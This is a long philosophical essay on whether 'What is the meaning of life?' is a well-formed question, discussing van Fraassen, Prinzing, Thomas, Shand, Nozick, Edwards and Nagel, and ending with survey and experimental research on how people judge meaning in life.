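Van Fraassen thinks it is a mistake to hope for an answer to "Why are we here?" that does not depend on anybody's interests, the sort of complete explanation that an all-knowing being would have. If such a being had no particular interests and never considered an event under one description rather than another, no why-question would occur to it. It would have all the information needed to answer any particular question, but that information is not by itself an explanation, just as a person cannot be older except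 in relation to somebody else.

His analysis is about explanation, so it fits people who want to know how human beings came to exist or what somebody made them for. It does not cover a person who wonders whether life matters, because that person is not asking why something is the case. Choosing a contrast class would not settle which standard to use for judging whether life matters.

### Meaning as an answer to another question

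Michael Prinzing's *The Meaning of 'Life's Meaning'* applies a similar idea to every kind of meaning. In his schema, *X* means *Y* if and only if *Y* is a correct interpretation of *X*, that is, a correct answer to an interpretive question, *Z*.

Suppose a village church bell rings at three in the morning. If *Z* is "What is the ringer trying to tell us?", the bell means there is a fire. If *Z* is "What will come of this?", it means the villagers will lose sleep. Both claims are correct, and they do not conflict, because they answer different questions. A claim that mentions only *X* and *Y* leaves out *Z*, which determines whether the claim is true, but people talking about bells usually know what *Z* is.

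If Prinzing is right, "What is the meaning of life?" is incomplete in the same way, because it mentions *X* and asks for *Y* but does not specify *Z*. Prinzing argues that applying the schema to life explains why people talk about its meaning in so many ways, and makes sense of psychologists' findings on people's feeling that life is meaningful.

The nihilist's claim that "Life has no meaning" also leaves out *Z*. If it means that no interpretive question about life has a correct answer, it is almost certainly false, since biologists can say a good deal about how human beings came to exist. If it means only that human beings do not exist for any purpose, it may well be true, but then the nihilist has a particular *Z* in mind and should specify it. Tartaglia does this by explaining that he means human beings do not exist for a reason.

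We can't use the schema to work out what people want to know about life until we can tell which questions are interpretive. "How many human beings are there?" has a correct answer, about eight billion, but nobody would call that the meaning of life, so the question must not be interpretive. Many people would say that a question is interpretive if its answer helps to make sense of a thing, but that brings back the dispute about whether making sense of life includes knowing whether it matters.

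Willison (2017), in *The Ethics Of Meaning*, gives a single account of natural, cultural, linguistic, literary and ethical meaning, using "ethical" for the sense in which people speak of the meaning of life. On his account, all five share the role that meaning plays when people interpret things. He and Prinzing thus both allow that "meaning" has one general sense while the questions people ask with it differ. This removes much of the disagreement between the single-question view and the amalgam view, since both can be partly right.

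### Thomas on *Hamlet*

Thomas (2019), in *Meaningfulness as Sensefulness*, goes further and lists the questions. He agrees with Seachris that people who ask about the meaning of life want to make sense of it, but does not think they all need one long narrative. In his view, the meaning of life is whatever information a person needs to make sense of life, and different people need different information.

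Thomas looks at how people use the word "meaning" when they talk about ordinary events, to find out what kinds of information might count. A woman who sees lightning and asks what it means might want to know what caused it, or whether it will burn the house down. When he finds a stranger in his office and asks, "What is the meaning of this?", he mostly wants to know what the stranger intends. Someone who asks about a flurry of moves in a chess game may want to hear the story of the moves. If the event is a gesture or a remark, the person may want to know what it signifies.

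Thomas shows that all five of these kinds of answer could be given to a single question. In his example, a friend turns to him at the end of a production of *Hamlet* and asks, "What was the meaning of that?" The director is famous for outlandish experiments, but this production was mediocre and conventional.

| Kind of meaning | What the friend may want to know | The same question about human life |
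|---|---|---|
| Message | What is the moral of the play? | What does our existence signify? |
| Narrative | What happened in the plot? | What happens within life? |
| Purpose | Why did the director choose to do this? | Why did someone create us? Or what aim do we share? |
| Impact | What will this do to the director's career? | What will our existence result in? |
| Origin | What on earth led to this? | What caused us to exist? |

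The friend most likely wants the moral. But if he lost track of the plot, or knows the director's earlier work, one of the other answers would be right. Thomas thinks the same is true of life. Which piece of information counts as "the" meaning depends on what the asker does not know and wants to know. If a person is confused only about where human beings came from, an account of their origin will be enough. A person who knows nothing and wants to know everything may need the whole story.

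Thomas thinks some of the five meanings are likelier than others when people ask about life. He sets message-meaning aside, because people in an existential crisis are not worried about whether their lives are a kind of message. He thinks they usually want to know about their origin or a creator's purpose, and perhaps about what their existence will lead to. They seldom ask what aim human beings share, since people do not usually think there is one, or what happens in life, since they already know roughly.

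The *Hamlet* example shows that one sentence can serve several purposes without confusing anyone, and that a helpful listener should find out what the friend missed. But the account fits people who ask better than people who already know. The Presbyterian who learned her catechism as a child has no gap in her knowledge to fill, yet she can still say that the meaning of life is to glorify God. Thomas could reply that she is speaking to people who might not know. But whether what she says is true depends on what human beings are for, not on anyone's ignorance.

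None of Thomas's five questions is about whether life matters. Impact comes closest, but the bacteria that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen had an enormous impact, and people can know this and still wonder whether it mattered. Thomas measures a life's meaningfulness separately, by how much there is to say in answer to each question and how strongly it all connects, multiplied by how intelligible it is. By this measure, a heart surgeon's life has a more meaningful impact than that of someone devoted to a pet cat. But Mawson's notorious murderer, whose impact includes films and gun laws, would also score well, so we still need a standard for judging whether what happened was worth anything.

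### Whose answer is correct

Thomas also claims that a thing's meanings are relative to people with particular beliefs, though this does not follow from the *Hamlet* example. For example, lightning has an origin-meaning to do with electrically charged particles for people who know some physics, but a very different one for someone who believes that Thor causes it. Thomas adds that "objective meaning" would be incoherent if it meant something independent of every perspective, because only someone with a perspective can perceive a meaning.

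A person's interests can determine which question they are asking, but not which answer is true. The father's interests determine whether he is asking about visitors or about wiring, but once he has asked about the wiring, they don't affect whether there is a short circuit. Similarly, the physicist and the believer in Thor may both be asking what causes lightning. They give different answers, but Thor does not cause lightning for anyone. Van Fraassen accepts that a request for the events leading up to something might allow an answer about witches' spells, because working out what someone has asked comes before judging whether an answer is any good.

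Thomas does not want to say that all perspectives are equally good. He points out that people can base the meanings they perceive on false beliefs, biases or bad reasoning, and that most of us care about this. We may hope to see the meaning that "a properly informed and clear-thinking human being" would see. But he needs to explain what makes such a person better informed. The obvious explanation is that this person knows what really caused the lightning. If so, there is a fact about its cause that does not depend on anyone's perspective, and the question about origins has an objective answer after all. Perceiving a meaning does require a perspective, but so does perceiving a mountain, and the mountain does not depend on anyone's perspective.

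Thomas could instead say that a perspective is better informed if its beliefs fit together well. Then a believer in Thor with a consistent mythology might be as well informed as a physicist, which Thomas does not seem to want. Prinzing's schema avoids this problem because it requires the answer to be correct. Thomas would lose little by adding the same requirement, since he could still say that the asker's concerns determine which question needs an answer.

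A purpose of our own is different, because people's beliefs and intentions partly determine it. If most people came to share an aim, they would give humanity an aim it did not have before. But this is no more mysterious than a club's members giving the club a purpose, and an outsider can still be wrong about what that purpose is.

### Shand on the way to Prague

In *A Meaningful life*, Shand takes roughly the view that supplying a context doesn't help, because the question requires people to do without one. He compares asking for *the* meaning of life with asking for *the* way from London to Prague, or *the* way to play the Sibelius Violin Concerto. Without knowing who is asking and in what circumstances, he says, these requests are not properly formed and have no definitive answer. In his view, there are only meaningful lives, each meaningful for the person who lives it.

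The comparison introduces a longer argument:

1. Things have value and significance only for limited beings who live in the world in a particular way.
2. People who ask for the meaning of life want a meaning that goes beyond whatever individuals find valuable, so they are asking how life looks from no particular standpoint at all.
3. From no standpoint, nothing would be more valuable or significant than anything else.
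4. Meaning requires such differences.
5. So nothing could be the meaning of life in the sense that people usually intend.

Shand calls the impossible standpoint a "view from nowhere" and thinks it would show a completely featureless world. A meaning found there would be like an object that is both round and not round, and nobody thinks the world is worse for lacking one of those. People therefore have no reason to regard their own meanings as second best, since there could not have been anything better. Ayer complained in part that an objective purpose would be useless unless we chose to accept it. Shand notes that his own view goes further, since he thinks there could not be such a purpose.

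The example of the road to Prague does not support so strong a conclusion. If a traveller asks a travel agent for the way from London to Prague, the agent will complete the request by asking "By train or by air?" and then answer it. There are several good routes, but some are wrong, such as heading west across the Atlantic, and the train timetable is the same for everybody. Shand also takes people's difficulty in saying what the meaning of life is as a sign that something is wrong with the question. But people would struggle just as much to say whether Anna is ready if they did not know what for, and they also struggle with hard questions that have nothing wrong with them.

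His second step is doubtful too, because many people who ask about the meaning of life are not trying to leave every standpoint behind. A believer who wonders what God made human beings for wants to know what matters to God. Shand treats a God's-eye view as another name for the view from nowhere, but a God who wants some things more than others does not see everything as equally important. Van Fraassen makes a similar point about explanation when he says that an all-knowing being with interests would ask questions that depended on context as much as ours do. Someone could still deny that a creator's wishes have any authority over us, but that is an objection to the believer's standard and does not show that the believer's question lacks one.

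The third step is more convincing. "This matters, but not to anybody, and not by any measure" is hard to make sense of. Shand overstates the point when he says that a view from nowhere would remove every feature of the world, since physicists can say that one star is heavier than another without saying which matters more. He needs only the weaker claim that nothing matters more than anything else unless there is some standard for it to matter by. A philosopher who believes in values that hold for every possible being would not deny this, but would insist that the standard is the same for everybody.

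Even if things can matter only from some standpoint, people could still share that standpoint. Hay nourishes cows but not people, so whether a food is nourishing depends on what kind of animal eats it. Yet whether hay nourishes people does not depend on each person's opinion, because human beings have much the same digestion. Some things may likewise matter to human beings generally, because all of us begin as helpless children and depend on other people.

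Shand's own account leaves room for a general answer. He says that values arise first from a form of life, such as the human one, and that an individual's character and time of life then narrow them. Near the end of his essay he allows that a form of life may have "common features" that make for meaningful lives in general. He would reply that human beings are so varied that a life that suits one person may not satisfy another. That is a good reason not to tell other people how to live, but people also differ in what they can eat, and some nutritional advice still applies to everyone. An answer based on what human beings share might be rather general, but it would still be more than one person's opinion.

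Shand also thinks that people probably cannot ultimately be wrong about whether their lives are meaningful, unless they are untruthful with themselves. But Willison treats fulfilment as a symptom of meaning, not as meaning itself. On that view, a man could feel fulfilled by a life's work that rests on a fraud he knows nothing about, and his feeling would be misleading. If Willison is right, even a single person's standpoint includes more than how things seem to them.

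### Which context is missing

The arguments do not all show that the same thing is missing.

| Argument | What it shows that people need | Kind of context |
|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein on the sun | A use for the words in the new case | Conversational context |
| Van Fraassen on why-questions | Alternatives, and a kind of reason | Conversational context |
| Prinzing's schema | An interpretive question | Conversational context |
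| Thomas on *Hamlet* | The asker's concerns and gaps in knowledge | Conversational context |
| Shand on the view from nowhere | Some standpoint from which things can matter more or less | A standard |

Conversational context is usually easy to supply, since a listener can ask for it. A standard is harder to supply, because people may want to know whether life matters without knowing what standard to judge it by. A friend can suggest standards, such as what other people need or what will last, but the asker has to decide which of them would answer the question.

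None of these arguments shows that a person must know of a larger whole that human life belongs to before asking what life means. Even if Tartaglia is right that a meaning would have to come from a wider context, the asker does not have to supply that context, just as someone can ask who the king of France is without knowing whether France has a king.

It is fair to call the question ill-formed when the asker rejects every standard, like the man who turned down every cause, divine plan and personal project. Someone who would reject even a standard that held for every possible being is asking for a judgement while ruling out everything that could make it correct. Shand's argument applies to that person, but not to someone who finds the available standards too narrow and wonders whether there is a wider one.

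## Whether everything taken together can have a meaning

People who find every standard too narrow can keep looking for a wider one. A bus driver might judge her work by what it does for her town, then wonder what the town does for humanity, and then what humanity does for the universe. The series seems bound to stop at everything there is, because nothing lies outside that. If things get their meaning from a wider context, everything taken together can't have one:

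1. A thing has a meaning only because of its place in something wider.
2. Nothing is wider than everything taken together.
3. So everything taken together has no meaning.

Step 2 is true by definition, as long as there is such a thing as everything taken together. Step 1 needs more support. Chang and Pitassi (2020), in *The Relational Account of Meaning in Life*, quote Nozick's view that asking about a thing's meaning is roughly asking "how it connects up to what is outside it".

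In *Ultimate Meaning*, Weinberg (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about a single life. She defines a point as a valued end, and argues that ends lie outside the efforts they justify, as a race lies outside the training for it. A whole life includes all the ends a person pursues, so nothing remains outside it to give the effort of living a point. But not every end is separate from the activity that serves it. Two friends who talk all evening may want nothing beyond the conversation, and it would be odd to call their evening pointless.

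Even if the argument about everything succeeds, it doesn't rule out a meaning for human life. Most people who ask about the meaning of life are asking about human beings, who are only part of everything. Human beings have a place in the history of life on Earth, and perhaps in a creator's plans. If there is a God, the argument shows at most that God and the creation together have no meaning, which leaves open whether God gives human life a meaning.

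### From the whole to its parts

People often also conclude that nothing within the universe has a meaning. This does not follow from the first three steps without another premise, that a thing can get a meaning from something wider only if the wider thing has a meaning of its own. Given that premise, if every series of wider contexts ends in everything taken together, and everything taken together has no meaning, then nothing within it can get a meaning from a wider context.

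The extra premise is false of many things that depend on a wider context. Everything taken together has no location, because nothing surrounds it, but Oslo is still in Norway. The word "cheese" means what it does because of its place in English, but English as a whole doesn't mean anything. People give words their meanings by talking to each other, without help from anything bigger, and Schmidtz thinks they can give meaning to one another's lives in much the same way.

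The premise is more plausible for things that are useful only as a means. A spoke supports a wheel, and the wheel supports a cart. If nobody wants anything the cart could carry, there is no point in mending the spoke. But if the cart carries bread to hungry children, mending the spoke has a point even if nobody knows what the universe is for.

Schmidtz thinks that pessimists often look for somewhere a life has no impact, such as the cosmos, and conclude that it has no impact anywhere. He considers this a fundamental error and recommends looking where a life does have an impact, such as in a family. In *Neutral Nihilism*, Tartaglia (2025) makes a related complaint about other nihilists. He argues that saying human life has no cosmic goal is a description, but that both gloomy and cheerful nihilists treat it as the kind of evaluation people make in social life, such as a complaint that a colleague's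 project has no goal.

### Nozick and the unlimited

Nozick came to consider the widest context by thinking about limits. According to Moncavo, he held that people who look for meaning are trying to get beyond the limits of their own lives, for example by raising children, seeking the truth or helping others. But these things have limits too. However much a life connects with, a person can imagine drawing a boundary around all of it and ask what it all means. Nozick thought that people could do this even with a messiah, by asking how important it is to save the inhabitants of the third planet of a minor star in an undistinguished galaxy.

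Nicholas Waghorn, whose 2014 book Stegall reviews in *Nothingness and the Meaning of Life*, calls this difficulty "the problem of reflexive iteration". Waghorn tried to show that the concept of nothing could stop the series, reasoning that nobody can draw a boundary around nothing, but he concluded that he had failed.

One could object that Nozick's standard is too demanding. He replied that if meaning is a connection with a wider context, we should judge it by the widest context available, and that people ordinarily challenge a thing's meaning by finding a viewpoint from which it is unimportant. People do argue this way, but the challenge does not always succeed. A general may truthfully say that a skirmish had no effect on the war, even if it mattered enormously to the village where it took place.

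Many people expect God to end the series, and Nozick asked what about God could end it. Creating us would not be enough. He imagined that a child in some other civilisation had put our universe together as a toy, perhaps from prefabricated parts. The child would have made everything we can see, but it would not follow that the child's purposes were meaningful.

Nozick also told a fable in which God creates the world to give his own existence a meaning. God then sees that he has only made an object whose inhabitants are as purposeless as he is, so he decides that his own purpose will be to give them one. Nozick asked why two people could not do the same for each other, if God and human beings can. And if a purpose only has to give somebody a meaning, any purpose would do, including turning oxygen into carbon dioxide for the plants. God's plan would therefore have to be meaningful for some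 other reason.

The reason Nozick considered was that God is unlimited, so nobody could step back and see God as one small thing among others. Something unlimited would leave nothing out, whereas something infinite can still leave things out. There are infinitely many numbers, but they don't include trees, and time might be endless in both directions while still being only time.

By step 1, however, something with nothing outside it can't have a meaning. Nozick saw two ways to respond. Perhaps the words "meaningful" and "meaningless" do not apply to the unlimited, in which case it is hard to see how a connection with it could make anybody's life meaningful. Or perhaps the unlimited is its own meaning. *Transcending Limits*, a short paper on Nozick's chapter, explains that he compared it with an infinite set, which can stand in relations that no finite set can. For example, the even numbers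 are only some of the whole numbers, but a mathematician can pair them off one for one:

1 ↔ 2, 2 ↔ 4, 3 ↔ 6, …, *n* ↔ 2*n*

The whole numbers can be paired one to one with just a part of themselves, with none left over. No finite set can be paired this way. The comparison shows that limitless things can have surprising properties, but it doesn't show that they can be their own meaning. Mathematicians can write down the rule that pairs the numbers, but nobody has written down anything similar for meaning.

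Some critics object that the idea of the unlimited is incoherent. If it leaves nothing out, it must include contradictory properties, such as being entirely at rest and being in motion. Nozick himself noticed that to exist seems to be to exist as one thing and not another, so something that included everything would not, strictly speaking, exist.

Cherny (2020), in *A Defense of Robert Nozick's Theory of the Meaning of Life*, answers this objection with ideas from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas believed that God is unlimited in the sense of lacking no perfection, not in the sense of being made up of everything there is. In his view, creatures have partly whatever God has fully. Similarly, a fluent speaker of French can say anything a beginner can, without making the beginner's mistakes. A God who is unlimited in this sense need not be both moving and at rest.

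This avoids the contradiction, but it makes God distinct from trees and cupboards, so someone could draw a boundary around God after all. Aquinas could reply that nothing good would lie outside the boundary, because whatever is good in a tree comes from God. That may be the best reply, but it stops the series by appealing to God's goodness, no longer to the idea that God leaves nothing out.

Nozick eventually appealed to value too. He thought people might get meaning from the unlimited by connecting with it, as Western religions teach, or by being unlimited in their own deepest nature, as some Indian philosophers hold. But he did not want meaning to depend on whether anything unlimited exists. As Chang and Pitassi explain, he decided a series of meanings can end in something with intrinsic value, because people have to look beyond a thing to find its meaning but not to find its intrinsic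 value. A woman who looks after her brother connects her life with someone valuable, whether or not he is part of a larger scheme.

On this view step 1 still holds, so everything taken together has no meaning. Nozick gives up the premise that only something with a meaning can give meaning to anything else. The universe might have no meaning but contain many things worth caring about, and those things could make lives meaningful.

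Moncavo doubts this is stable. If an unlimited being existed, a connection with it would presumably be worth more than a connection with a brother, and someone could then ask whether the brother is valuable enough to give a life meaning. But having less value is different from having none. Nozick made the same point about meaning, writing that there are "many numbers between zero and infinity".

Other critics attack step 1 itself. Metz points out that people seem to make their lives more meaningful by overcoming an addiction or refusing to let others boss them around, neither of which essentially connects them with anything valuable outside themselves. Chang and Pitassi think Nozick could explain some of Metz's examples. A physicist who discovers a new particle, for instance, is in touch with the world as it really is. But they argue that a being could have a meaningful life solely through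 relations internal to itself. If they are right, the universe would not lack a meaning merely because there is nothing outside it.

### Why there is anything at all

Some people who want the widest context ask why anything exists. In *Why* (1967), Edwards argues that they may mean either of two things by "why". The playwright Edward Albee, who said he was neither for nor against God, called "Why we are here" an impenetrable question. Edwards thinks Albee was asking whether there is a God and what purposes God might have for us. Edwards calls this the *theological* "why" and accepts that it makes sense, because Albee knew what kind of answer he was looking for even though he didn't know whether it was true.

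Others, told that God made us for a purpose, would still ask why there is a God with this purpose and not another, or why there is a God at all. Edwards calls this the *superultimate* "why" and considers it meaningless. When people ask why an army collapsed or a car stalled, they assume that something else could explain it, or at least an earlier state of the same thing. If someone asks why everything exists, and "everything" leaves nothing out, then nothing else is left to explain it. The word "why" has then lost its usual sense, and nobody has given it a new one.

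Edwards suggests that people miss this because they picture the universe as a huge box with things in it, and a box can have a maker. Voltaire began one list of questions with why girls in half of Europe prayed in Latin, which they did not understand, and ended it with "Why is there anything?", as if that were the same kind of question.

Edwards does not rely on the positivists' test, and his argument is compatible with belief in God. It does not affect most questions about life's meaning, such as "What are human beings for?", because they are not about everything. His argument applies to someone who would reject God's purposes as an answer merely because they leave God unexplained.

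If explanations must come from outside what they explain, "Why does everything exist?" falsely presupposes that something lies outside everything. But calling the question meaningless is too strong. "What is the largest prime?" makes sense even though logic alone rules out every answer, which is a counterexample to Edwards's view that a question makes sense only if at least one answer is logically possible.

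The philosopher John Wisdom thought that people who ask what everything means need not be asking about something outside it. Fox retells Wisdom's story about a child who asks what holds up all things. An old man says that a giant does. When the child asks what holds up the giant, he says an elephant, then a tortoise, and finally tells the child to run away. Wisdom compared the question of life's meaning instead to one people may ask after watching a play from beginning to end. They ask what the play meant because they want to see how its parts make up a whole, not to hear about a further act.

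Fox objects that a play makes sense to us only because we know that a playwright wrote it and actors came together to perform it, so understanding a play does depend on something outside it. This is true of plays, but not of everything people make sense of. A girl puzzled by the moon's changing shape will understand it once she sees how the sun, the Earth and the moon move relative to each other, without needing to know about anything beyond them. On the sense-making reading, then, everything taken together could have a meaning if its parts fit together in a way people could grasp. Wisdom's comparison helps less with purpose, since nobody can tell what a thing is for just by seeing that it is well arranged.

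Fox prefers to reply that a being that exists necessarily, such as God, could explain everything, including itself, without standing outside everything. Asking what explains God would then be a mistake. Fox also accuses Edwards of begging the question, because Edwards separates his two kinds of "why" by whether God would count as an answer, and so assumes from the start that God could not answer the superultimate one.

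The accusation is partly fair. Edwards mentions theologians who believe that God exists necessarily, but says only that his imagined questioner would probably side with most Western philosophers since Hume and Kant, who reject the idea. But his main argument rests on the claim that nothing explains itself, and calling something necessary does not refute that claim. Mathematicians think there could not have been a largest prime, and they can still ask why there isn't one and answer with a proof. A believer would have to say what takes the place of that proof in God's case.

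The world God made raises a further difficulty. If God had to make exactly this world, then nothing in it could have been different, down to the number of leaves on each tree. If God was free to make another, as most believers hold, his necessary existence doesn't explain why he made this one. Ayer had the same worry when he called God's choice of purpose a brute fact.

Even a complete explanation might not supply a meaning. Many philosophers believe that numbers exist necessarily, but that doesn't make anyone's life more meaningful. Fox bases meaning on God's judgement instead, saying that we would be exactly as significant as God deemed us to be. God's necessity would end the series of explanations, but God's judgement would still have to make us matter, and the toy universe shows that a maker's judgement is not obviously enough.

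### Nagel on stepping back

In Nagel (1971), *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers why people feel that life is absurd, and finds most of their reasons poor. People often remark that nothing they do now will matter in a million years. If so, he replies, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that nothing they do now will matter then. Nor does he think it would help to live longer or be larger. A life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it went on forever, and people who filled the whole universe could be just as absurd as people of the present size. (Guy Kahane has argued that our cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone in the universe, which is a different matter from size.)

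People also complain that they study in order to earn, earn in order to eat and eat in order to keep going, and then die, so the whole sequence has no final purpose. Nagel answers that chains of reasons often end within life. People need no further reason to take an aspirin for a headache or pull a child's hand away from a hot stove. If every reason needed another reason outside it, a reason from outside life would need one too, so looking there wouldn't help. Aristotle similarly thought that some things must be worth wanting for their own sake.

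Nagel nevertheless thinks that life is absurd. He calls a situation absurd when there is a conspicuous gap between what someone aspires to or pretends and how things really are, as when a man's trousers fall down while he is being knighted. Human beings can't help taking their lives seriously, but they can also step back and see themselves as they might see an ant struggling up a heap of sand. From that viewpoint they can doubt the things they are serious about, and any defence of those things takes some of them for granted. They then go back to being serious, much as someone who can't prove that they are awake goes on trusting their eyes.

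A larger purpose would not remove the doubt, because people who can step back from their own aims can also step back from the progress of science or the glory of God. On Nagel's account, the unlimited being that Nozick considered would not help either, because the doubt comes from our ability to question our reasons, not from being connected to something too small. Schmidtz quotes Nagel as writing that "Justifications come to an end when we are content to have them end."

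That remark makes stopping sound too much like a matter of mood. A fanatic may be content with where his reasons end. The woman at the stove has a better claim to stop where she does, because a burn would hurt the child whether or not she feels content. Being able to doubt a reason does not show that it is a bad one. Nagel accepts this, since he never claims that the view from further back shows that nothing matters. Shand's objection to a view from nowhere therefore does little to weaken Nagel's position.

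In *Life Absurd? Don't Be Ridiculous*, Velleman objects to Nagel that a man who loses his trousers in front of the Queen is ridiculous, not absurd. When Macbeth calls life a tale told by an idiot, the absurd thing is the tale, which signifies nothing, rather than the idiot's attempt to tell it. If Velleman is right, Nagel has described how people look when they take themselves seriously but has left open whether life itself signifies anything.

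Nagel returned to the subject in 2010, now asking how a person can bring a recognition of their "relation to the universe as a whole" into their own life. He knew that many analytic philosophers would accuse him of stretching a concept "beyond the conditions that give it meaning", since people ordinarily judge what makes sense by human purposes. Malachowski, in *Intelligibility without meaning*, finds that accusation arrogant, because people who feel uneasy about their place in the cosmos are not simply misusing words. But he thinks Nagel's question leaves too much open. Nagel asks about our relation to the universe "whatever that relation is", which might be one that nobody would want to bring into their life. A physicist might also answer the question by explaining how the universe works, without offering the consolation Nagel wanted.

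### Where a series of contexts could end

Someone who still thinks that meaning comes from wider contexts has to choose whether the series of contexts ends in something that is its own meaning, ends at a limit that nobody can explain, or never ends. The drawbacks of each option depend on whether the person wants an explanation or wants to know what makes life worthwhile.

| | If the person wants an explanation | If the person wants to know what makes life worthwhile |
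|---|---|---|
| Something that is its own meaning | Something has to explain itself | Something has to be an exception to the rule that meaning comes from outside |
| An unexplained limit | One fact has no reason | The person has to rely on something that they could still doubt |
| An endless series | Each thing has an explanation, but perhaps the series does not | Each thing depends on the next for its worth, so perhaps none has any |

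The original argument would not apply to an endless series, because if every context had a wider one, there would be no widest context for step 2 to be about. Similarly, in standard set theory every set belongs to a larger one, and there is no set of all sets. An endless series may be good enough for explanation. If each day's weather results from the previous day's, and there was never a first day, a meteorologist can still explain the weather on any day.

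Worth is different if each thing has to borrow it from the next. Suppose a man needs ten pounds, and his neighbour promises to lend it to him once her own neighbour has lent it to her, and so on down an endless street. He never gets the money unless somebody already has ten pounds.

An unexplained limit is less of a problem than people tend to think. Physicists may one day reach a law that they can't derive from any other, and the explanations that depend on it would still hold. Similarly, the woman at the stove has a good reason to act even if she can't say why pain is bad. The limit matters more to somebody who wanted a reason that no one could doubt, but Nagel gives good grounds for thinking that no context, however wide, could provide one.

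The hardest option to defend is that something is its own meaning, because whoever accepts it has to explain why there is only one such thing. Nozick answered that limited beings have to go beyond their limits to find meaning, whereas the unlimited has nowhere further to go. But this only restates the rule that meaning requires a wider context, which the unlimited breaks. If one thing can have a meaning without a wider context, anyone who holds the rule needs a reason to deny that a friendship, or human life as a whole, could have one too.

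## How people understand the question in surveys and experiments

Philosophers often rely on claims about what people want when they ask about the meaning of life. Shand thinks they want a meaning that goes beyond what any individual values, Thomas thinks they usually want to know about their origin or a creator's purpose, and Mawson thinks they want several things at once. Surveys and experiments can test these claims, but in most existing studies, researchers ask about a single life, usually the participant's own, rather than life as a whole.

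### How the wording changes the answers

The clearest evidence about wording comes from Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Find Meaning in Life* (2018), which compares two surveys of American adults from late 2017. In September, 4,867 people answered in their own words. The question mentioned "a satisfying life", then asked what they found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying" about their lives and what kept them going. In December, 4,729 people rated how much meaning and fulfilment they drew from each of 15 possible sources on a list.

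| Source | Mentioned it in their own words | Said it gave them "a great deal" of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 69% | 69% |
| Job or career | 34% | About a third |
| Religious faith | 20% | 36% |
| Pets | 5% | 45% |

Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the ninefold difference in answers about pets probably came from the question format rather than a change in people's views over three months. The open question shows what comes to mind first, while the list shows what people will agree to when reminded of it. The format also affected answers about work. In their own words, 48% of college graduates mentioned their jobs, compared with 24% of people who had never been to college, but when given the list, the two groups hardly differed. Pew Research Center concludes that graduates may not find more meaning in their jobs but are more likely to think of them.

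Mawson expected people to react similarly to a list of possible readings of the question. Pew's results don't confirm his prediction, because its list contained sources of meaning rather than readings, but they do show that people's first answers can leave out things they care about a great deal.

Silver, van Kessel and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, extended the open question to 18,850 adults in 17 countries and territories. People most often mentioned family in 14 of them, health in Spain, material well-being in South Korea, and their society and its institutions in Taiwan. In the United States 15% mentioned religion, but no more than 5% did anywhere else.

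Some of that last difference may come from how the survey was conducted. Americans answered online and got the longer wording, which included "What keeps you going and why?" Everyone else answered a shorter version over the phone. A person might mention God when asked what keeps them going, but not when asked which aspects of life they find satisfying.

The share of people who did not understand the question, did not know how to answer it or did not want to answer ranged from 1% in Spain to 23% in the United States. The American figure does not by itself show that the question is defective, because it combines people who were confused with people who were unwilling to answer, and skipping a question on a screen is easier than refusing an interviewer.

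A bigger problem is that Silver and colleagues describe the question as being about "the meaning of life", when it was about what people find meaningful, fulfilling *or* satisfying in their own lives. One woman in Taiwan mentioned the island's many convenience stores and its good public health insurance. That is a sensible answer to the question she was asked, but it doesn't address the one that troubled Tolstoy.

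### What people count as a meaningful life

Experimenters have also asked people to judge other people's lives, which gives better evidence about what they mean by "meaningful". In six experiments with 2,539 participants, people judged a life more meaningful if the person felt interested, engaged and fulfilled and, independently, if the life had good effects on others. They thought fulfilment added some meaning even if it came from a senseless activity such as copying the dictionary by hand. But they did not think people engaged in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, however fulfilled those people felt.

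The dictionary result bears on Richard Taylor's claim that Sisyphus's life would be meaningful if he had an intense desire to roll stones. Metz was reluctant to say that Taylor had changed the subject, and the result gives Metz some support, because participants also thought that the right state of mind could add meaning to a pointless task. They did not go as far as Taylor, because they also cared about what a life achieves. The finding about immoral lives is evidence against any account that measures meaning by impact alone, at least as a description of how people use the word. Such an account would count the life of Mawson's notorious murderer as meaningful because he had an enormous impact.

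Two other experiments started from the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a meaningful life involves active engagement in worthwhile projects. In one, participants rated lives as more meaningful if the people living them were successful, competent and engaged in valuable goals. In the other, participants also responded to the order of events and to how well the events formed a whole. So neither sense-making nor value alone seems to cover everything people mean by a meaningful life. Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich have extended this research to the LISS panel, a large sample of Dutch households, in a preregistered study that, like the earlier experiments, uses short descriptions of imaginary people's lives.

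Psychologists who study how people feel about their own lives often distinguish three dimensions of meaning: coherence, purpose, and significance or mattering. These roughly match the three groups into which Seachris sorts the senses of "meaning". In *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, Martela and Steger (2023) use a questionnaire designed to measure each dimension separately. If people's answers to the statements about purpose correlate more closely with each other than with their answers about coherence, purpose and coherence count as separate *factors*. Significance and mattering overlap but are not quite the same, since a hermit might find life well worth living and still think that it makes no difference to anybody else.

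Separate factors can't establish the amalgam view, though they would seem to favour it. Speed and accuracy are separate factors in typing, yet "How well does she type?" is one question that covers both. Conversely, if everyone with a clear purpose also found life easy to understand, purpose and coherence would form a single factor, although the words would still mean different things. Factor analysis shows which feelings occur together in a group of people, but not whether someone who asks about meaning is asking for one thing.

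Many questionnaires ask people whether they agree with statements such as "My life is meaningful" without defining "meaningful". Critics object that there is no agreed definition of meaning in life, so nobody knows what people are agreeing to. Researchers can answer that they want to find out what people base such judgements on, which they could not do if they gave people a definition first. That is a reasonable answer, but leaving the word undefined makes the ratings hard to use as evidence for any one definition.

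### Trees, word puzzles and Kafka

If meaning is sense-making, people who have just seen something orderly might find their lives more meaningful. Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013), in *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, tested this with 16 photographs of trees. Some participants saw the seasons in a repeating order, and others saw the same photographs in a random order. Two further studies used sets of three words that either had a hidden link ("playing", "credit" and "report" all go with "card") or had none. In all four studies, with 443 people in total, those who had seen the orderly material reported more meaning in their lives.

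Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016), in *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, repeated two of the four studies with the original materials, far more people and a preregistered analysis, but did not reproduce the result. In the tree study, 478 people rated the meaning in their lives from 1 to 7. The average was 4.80 after the natural order of the seasons, 4.68 after a different repeating order and 4.64 after a random order, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the word study, with 291 people, the average was slightly lower after the linked words (4.68) than after the unlinked ones (4.83), though that difference could be chance too.

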